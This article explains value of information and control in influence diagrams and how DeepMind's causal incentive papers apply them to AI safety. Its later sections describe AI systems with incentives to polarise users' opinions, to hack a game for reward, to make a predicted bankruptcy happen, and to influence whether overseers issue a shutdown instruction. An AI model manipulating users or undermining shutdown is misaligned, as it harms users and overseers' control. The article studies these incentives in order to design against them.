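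The value of revelation is zero in this example. The company will see the forecast before ordering anyway, and it expects to earn 80 whether the forecast is "high" or "low".

In practice, a company can usually choose only among imperfect forecasts at different prices. With a forecast that is right 90% of the time, the company would earn 90 before paying for the forecast, so it should pay at most 10 to upgrade to it.

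*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an AI textbook, has a similar example in which an agent must decide whether to call for help about a possible fire. The agent can check for smoke first, which lowers its utility by 20. The best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent controls the smoke without seeing whether there is a fire, expected utility falls to −23.2, because smoke no longer indicates fire. If the agent first sees whether there is a fire, expected utility rises to −2.0, but the textbook attributes this gain to observing the fire.

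The calculation is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst specifies what the agent observes when it controls a variable. Under the 2010 definition, the agent would choose in advance how smoke responds to fire, without seeing whether there is a fire. It would still have to give up 20 to check for smoke, so control would be worth less than it is by the textbook's figures.

### When the three measures agree

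In a Pearl causal model, the values of do, control and revelation are equal if x has no parents, or if x d-separates its parents from the value. D-separation means that knowing x closes every path between the parents and the value, whichever way its arrows point. Knowing x closes a path through x unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at x. A path is also closed if two of its arrows meet head to head at another variable that is not an ancestor of x.

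Shachter's examples illustrate both parts of the rule. If yesterday's stock price affects tomorrow's only through today's, then knowing today's price closes the path between them. A cold and a cat allergy are unrelated, but both cause sneezing, so observing a sneeze opens the path between them, and ruling out the allergy then makes a cold more likely. When x closes every path, learning the parents gives us no further information about the value once we know x.

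Setting x to its best value, x\*, affects the value V only through x. Learning that x = x\* might also tell us something about the parents of x, but this is irrelevant to V once we know x. Setting and learning therefore lead to the same prediction, P(V | do(x\*)) = P(V | x\*), so the do operation and revelation are worth the same.

The second step uses the fact that the value depends on the parents only through x, so the same x is best whatever the parents are. The best control function is therefore constant, and choosing it has the same effect as setting x to x\*. If x has no parents, every available function is constant, so do and control are the same intervention.

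Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the theorem with a disease in which exposure affects infection and infection affects health. Suppose half of a population is exposed, and 60% of those exposed and nobody else become infected. If health is worth 100 without infection and 40 with it, the expected value is 82. Preventing infection, learning that one is not infected, and making infection impossible at every level of exposure are each worth 18.

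The equality fails if exposure also harms health directly. Suppose exposure lowers the value by 10 whether or not infection follows, so the expected value is 77. Preventing infection raises this to 95, because the risk of exposure stays the same, and is still worth 18. Learning that one is not infected is worth about 20, because it is also evidence against exposure. Control is worth 18, the same as prevention, since no infection is best for everyone. This example and the tax example show that do and control can be worth the same even when the condition fails, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

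Shachter and Heckerman's business example shows why the choice of target matters. Product quality affects sales, and both affect profit. Quality has no parents, so all three measures are equal for it. They can differ for sales, because learning that sales are high is evidence that quality is high, while forcing sales up is not. A company might also want to control how sales respond to quality, and the value of that control may differ from the other two measures.

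When there are several decisions, what a person observes before a later decision can create further paths between a variable's parents and the value. Shachter and Heckerman discuss this case only briefly. One method they suggest is to replace each decision, starting with the last, with its best policy, a fixed rule from observations to choices. The analyst can then check d-separation in the resulting diagram.

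### Side effects and the monkey's paw

These calculations assume that the wizard changes only the target. In W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for wealth and gets it through his son's death. Shachter and Heckerman draw the wish as a decision that affects both wealth and family safety, which in turn affect happiness. An analyst who turned wealth into a decision would value a different intervention, one that leaves the son alive. The wish is not a direct intervention on wealth, because the man would be happier with the same wealth from another source.

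Ordinary decisions can fail in the same way. A system upgrade may fix the known bugs but introduce new ones, so it may be worth far less than fixing the bugs alone. Sales incentives can raise sales, but they also cost money, so they affect profit directly as well as through sales. In both cases the analyst has to add the decision itself to the diagram, with an arrow for each effect, and use that diagram to calculate the decision's value. Side effects can also be beneficial, so such a decision could be worth more than the value of control.

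## How do DeepMind's papers on AI incentives use these ideas?

Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help people choose. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed to "invert the perspective" and use the diagrams to predict how machine learning systems will behave. The decision node stands for the system's output, and the utility node for the objective that developers train the system to maximise. If training works perfectly, the system follows an optimal policy, one with the highest possible expected utility. If a variable is worth controlling, the system might then influence it in ways the developers dislike.

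A company buying a forecast needs to know how much control is worth, but AI developers often know only which variables affect which, not by how much. The DeepMind papers therefore mostly study what follows from the graph alone. In these papers, every arrow in a causal influence diagram represents a causal relationship. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits the graph produces it.

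### Intervention incentives

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". As in Shachter and Heckerman's definition, the agent chooses how a variable X depends on its parents, but in their version the new relationship may be random.

Their example is a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its utility. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and a rough estimate of walking distance based only on that count. Controlling physical activity would help because activity improves fitness. Controlling the step count would help because a more accurate count (after a firmware update, say) would allow better recommendations. Controlling the distance estimate would not help, because the system does not need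 it once it has the step count.

The graphical criterion has two steps:

1. Remove the arrow into the decision from every useless observation. An observation is useless if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect.
2. Check whether a directed path still leads from X to a utility node.

X has positive value of control in at least one model with that graph if and only if there is such a path. Previously, analysts had only Shachter's weaker condition from 1986, that X must be an ancestor of a utility node. The distance estimate meets the 1986 condition but fails the new one.

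A variable can be worth observing without being worth controlling. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system could benefit from observing them, but dirtying them without exercise would not make the user fitter.

In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues also consider a question-answering system that earns a reward for correct answers. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. The system therefore has an intervention incentive on events in the world. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, in which a random draw determines whether people read each answer. If they read it, the system's reward is zero. If nobody reads it, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The intervention incentive remains when nobody reads the answer, even though an unread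 answer cannot influence events. The concept of an intervention incentive therefore cannot explain by itself why the remedy works, and Everitt and colleagues had to consider separately whether the system could influence the world.

### Instrumental control incentives

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected to intervention incentives because an agent can have one on something it cannot influence. For example, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about, so we can infer little from the incentive about which moves the program will make.

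This is consistent with how decision analysts use the value of control, since Shachter and Heckerman's wizard is supposed to do things that the decision maker cannot. The concept is also useful in AI safety, because a diagram may leave out some of a system's abilities. Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration that certain sequences of moves make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to give itself a high reward without finishing the game. *Incentives from a causal perspective* likewise applies the value of control to what an agent would influence if it could. Its example is Mr Jones, who might value control of the weather because it affects how green his grass is.

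Carey and colleagues proposed a narrower "control incentive", which the 2021 paper renamed the instrumental control incentive. They defined it in a structural causal influence model, which is Pearl's structural causal model with some variables marked as decisions or utilities. A decision has no function until the agent chooses a policy, which then becomes its function. The statistician Philip Dawid had proposed a similar model in 2002. Carey and colleagues describe their model as a successor to Howard canonical form, which requires deterministic functions only for variables downstream of a decision. Their model requires them for every variable except the decisions.

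The 2021 paper defines the value of control in the same model. A soft intervention on X replaces its function with a new function g, which can use only the same parents and the same random disturbance. X has positive value of control if

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g],

where π is the agent's policy, U is total utility and U_g is total utility under the new function. The agent can adapt its policy to g, just as the company in the last section could profit from a forecast that was always wrong.

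The instrumental control incentive instead concerns what the agent's own decision achieves through X. Let X_d be the value X would take if the agent chose d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the decision's other effects stayed as they are. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

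Everitt and colleagues call this a hybrid of value of control and responsiveness. If X is unresponsive to the decision, X_d always equals X, so the two expectations are equal. They are also equal if X has no effect on utility. A graph therefore admits the incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. This criterion doesn't require removing useless observations first, because a path that has left the decision cannot return to it without forming a cycle.

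### The content recommender

The main safety example in the 2021 paper is a system that chooses social media posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. To illustrate the definition with numbers, suppose neutral posts keep a user moderate, polarising posts make the user extreme, and expected clicks are as follows.

| Posts shown | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from an extreme user |
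|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 3 |
| Polarising | 4 | 8 |

The optimal policy is to show polarising posts, which earn 8 clicks. The same posts would earn only 4 if the user kept the opinions that neutral posts would have left, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The user's original opinions have positive value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because the posts come too late to change them.

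Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. No path then leads from the posts through the changed opinions to utility. With the numbers above, the system would show neutral posts, which have 5 predicted clicks, compared with 4 for polarising ones. It still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it will look for posts that suit the user.

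The redesign works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. One suggestion is to train the model on posts offered individually. Carey's Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), defines the target as the clicks that the chosen posts would get if the user had the opinions that "inert" posts would have left them with. Developers can't observe these clicks directly, because the user's real clicks depend on their real opinions. Inferring them requires further assumptions, and Carey cites work from 2022 that provides one suitable set.

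Removing the incentive may not prevent the effect. Suppose moderate users would click on 6 polarising posts instead of 4. The redesigned system would then show polarising posts for their immediate appeal, and users would become extreme anyway. Carey's thesis describes such cases with the concept of an impact incentive, which comes from an extended version of the 2021 paper, retitled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. A graph admits an impact incentive if directed paths lead from the decision to both the variable and a utility node, even if the variable has no effect on utility.

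Developers can limit such side effects by penalising the system when opinions move away from the baseline. But the penalty makes the system's utility depend on opinions, so it creates an instrumental control incentive on them. The system gains by keeping opinions at the baseline, and may suppress extremist content from other people to do so. Carey recommends a penalty when developers know how the variable should behave. If developers object only to manipulation and are happy for users to discover new interests, it is more suitable to change the objective so that it ignores the system's effect on opinions.

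### Response incentives

Heckerman and Shachter ask whether a decision affects a variable. The DeepMind papers also cover the reverse question, whether a variable affects the decision. This question doesn't arise in the 1995 framework, where decisions have no causes. But someone predicting a system's behaviour can treat its decision as another variable with causes. There is a response incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one possible case.

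In the 2021 paper's example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school applicants attend, and the school affects their education and later grades. Gender has no effect on grades in this hypothetical case. An optimal predictor doesn't need to use gender, but it may need to use the high school, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. In general, a graph admits a response incentive on X if a directed path leads from X to the decision after we remove the useless observations.

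Everitt and colleagues connect this to counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction for an applicant would have been the same if their race had been different. They prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when there is a response incentive on race. Removing the high school from the model's inputs removes the incentive but may make the predictions less accurate. Value of information would be a poor guide to fairness here, because race has none in the original design, where every optimal policy is unfair, but can have some after the high school is removed, when the incentive is gone.

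A response incentive can also be desirable. Carey's thesis discusses a chatbot that maximises the time people spend talking to it. Its users need it to respond to a shutdown instruction, but they do not want it to influence whether they give one. An earlier proposal, utility indifference, compensates an agent with extra reward when the shutdown instruction arrives. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction, but it doesn't fully ensure that the agent accepts correction. Carey and Everitt (2023) therefore proposed further conditions, and proved that the system will not harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

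### How causal must a diagram be?

Heckerman and Shachter's test for a causal diagram concerns only what the decisions can affect. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues argue that this is too weak for studying incentives. A simple case with numbers shows the problem. Suppose an agent sets D to 0 or 1, X copies D, and utility equals X. X could also take the value 2, but no choice of D would bring this about. Now compare two graphs:

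- **Chain:** D → X → U. The decision affects utility through X.
- **Fork:** X ← D → U. Utility copies the decision directly, and X is a side effect.

The graphs give the same probabilities under every policy. Both are in canonical form and causal in Heckerman and Shachter's sense, but control of X matters only in the chain. In the chain, setting X to 2 raises utility from 1 to 2, so X has positive value of control. There is also an instrumental control incentive on X, because utility would fall from 1 to 0 if X took the value it has when D is 0. In the fork, neither change to X would affect utility.

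Heckerman and Shachter could answer that the value of control concerns an intervention on X, so the diagram should include that intervention as a decision. Two acts can then both set D to 1, while one leaves X alone and the other sets it to 2. Utility differs between these acts although D is the same. The fork now fails their test, because its only parent of utility is D. The chain passes, because utility cannot change unless X does. Adding the decision to scrub stained fingers solved the same problem in the smoking example. Everitt and colleagues concede that a diagram becomes fully causal if the modeller adds a new decision as a parent of every node.

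How much a modeller has to specify at the start is still in dispute. In the grade example, reversing the arrow between race and high school would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The reversed graph would also pass Heckerman and Shachter's test, since the prediction affects neither variable. But no path would then lead from race to the prediction, so the response incentive would disappear. The analysis in the DeepMind papers therefore requires the correct direction even for arrows between variables that the system cannot influence.

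Adding decisions would settle the direction, but the modeller would have to say what it means to intervene on race. Changing what an applicant writes on a form would not change which school they attended. The DeepMind papers follow Pearl in taking interventions as given, so Heckerman and Shachter's objection about the stolen money applies to them too. A user's clicks might depend on both their opinion and how they came to hold it. In that case, "the effect of changing the user's opinion" is ambiguous until the modeller says how the opinion is changed.

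### Limits of the graphical criteria

The criteria can rule out an incentive, but cannot establish that one is present or measure its strength. A graph can contain a path from posts through opinions to clicks even if the posts barely affect opinions. Carey notes that nobody has yet worked out how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. With enough experimental data, developers may be able to check a property such as fairness without using the graph.

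The results also depend on the assumptions that the modeller knows the causal structure and that the agent is good at maximising its utility. The first assumption is easier to defend for parts of the structure that developers design themselves, such as the reward and the inputs, than for people's opinions. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a fixed graph. Even a correct graph can be falsely reassuring if one variable is a proxy for another. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive to control one variable may then produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other.

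The 2021 theorems cover only a single decision. With several, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock whose combination is 9, 9. An agent that enters 9 first has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, but one that enters 8 first does not, because the second digit no longer matters. A modeller can still use the single-decision criteria to rule out incentives by treating every other decision as a chance variable, but a path in the resulting graph proves less than it would with a single decision.

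The answer can also depend on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey gives an example that he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A system uses Q-learning, which means that it estimates the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, a path leads from the action through the next state of the environment to utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the utility node is the estimate, there is no such path, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. The next state is then a side effect, although the system behaves in the same way and its influence on that state may be just as finely tuned to earning reward.
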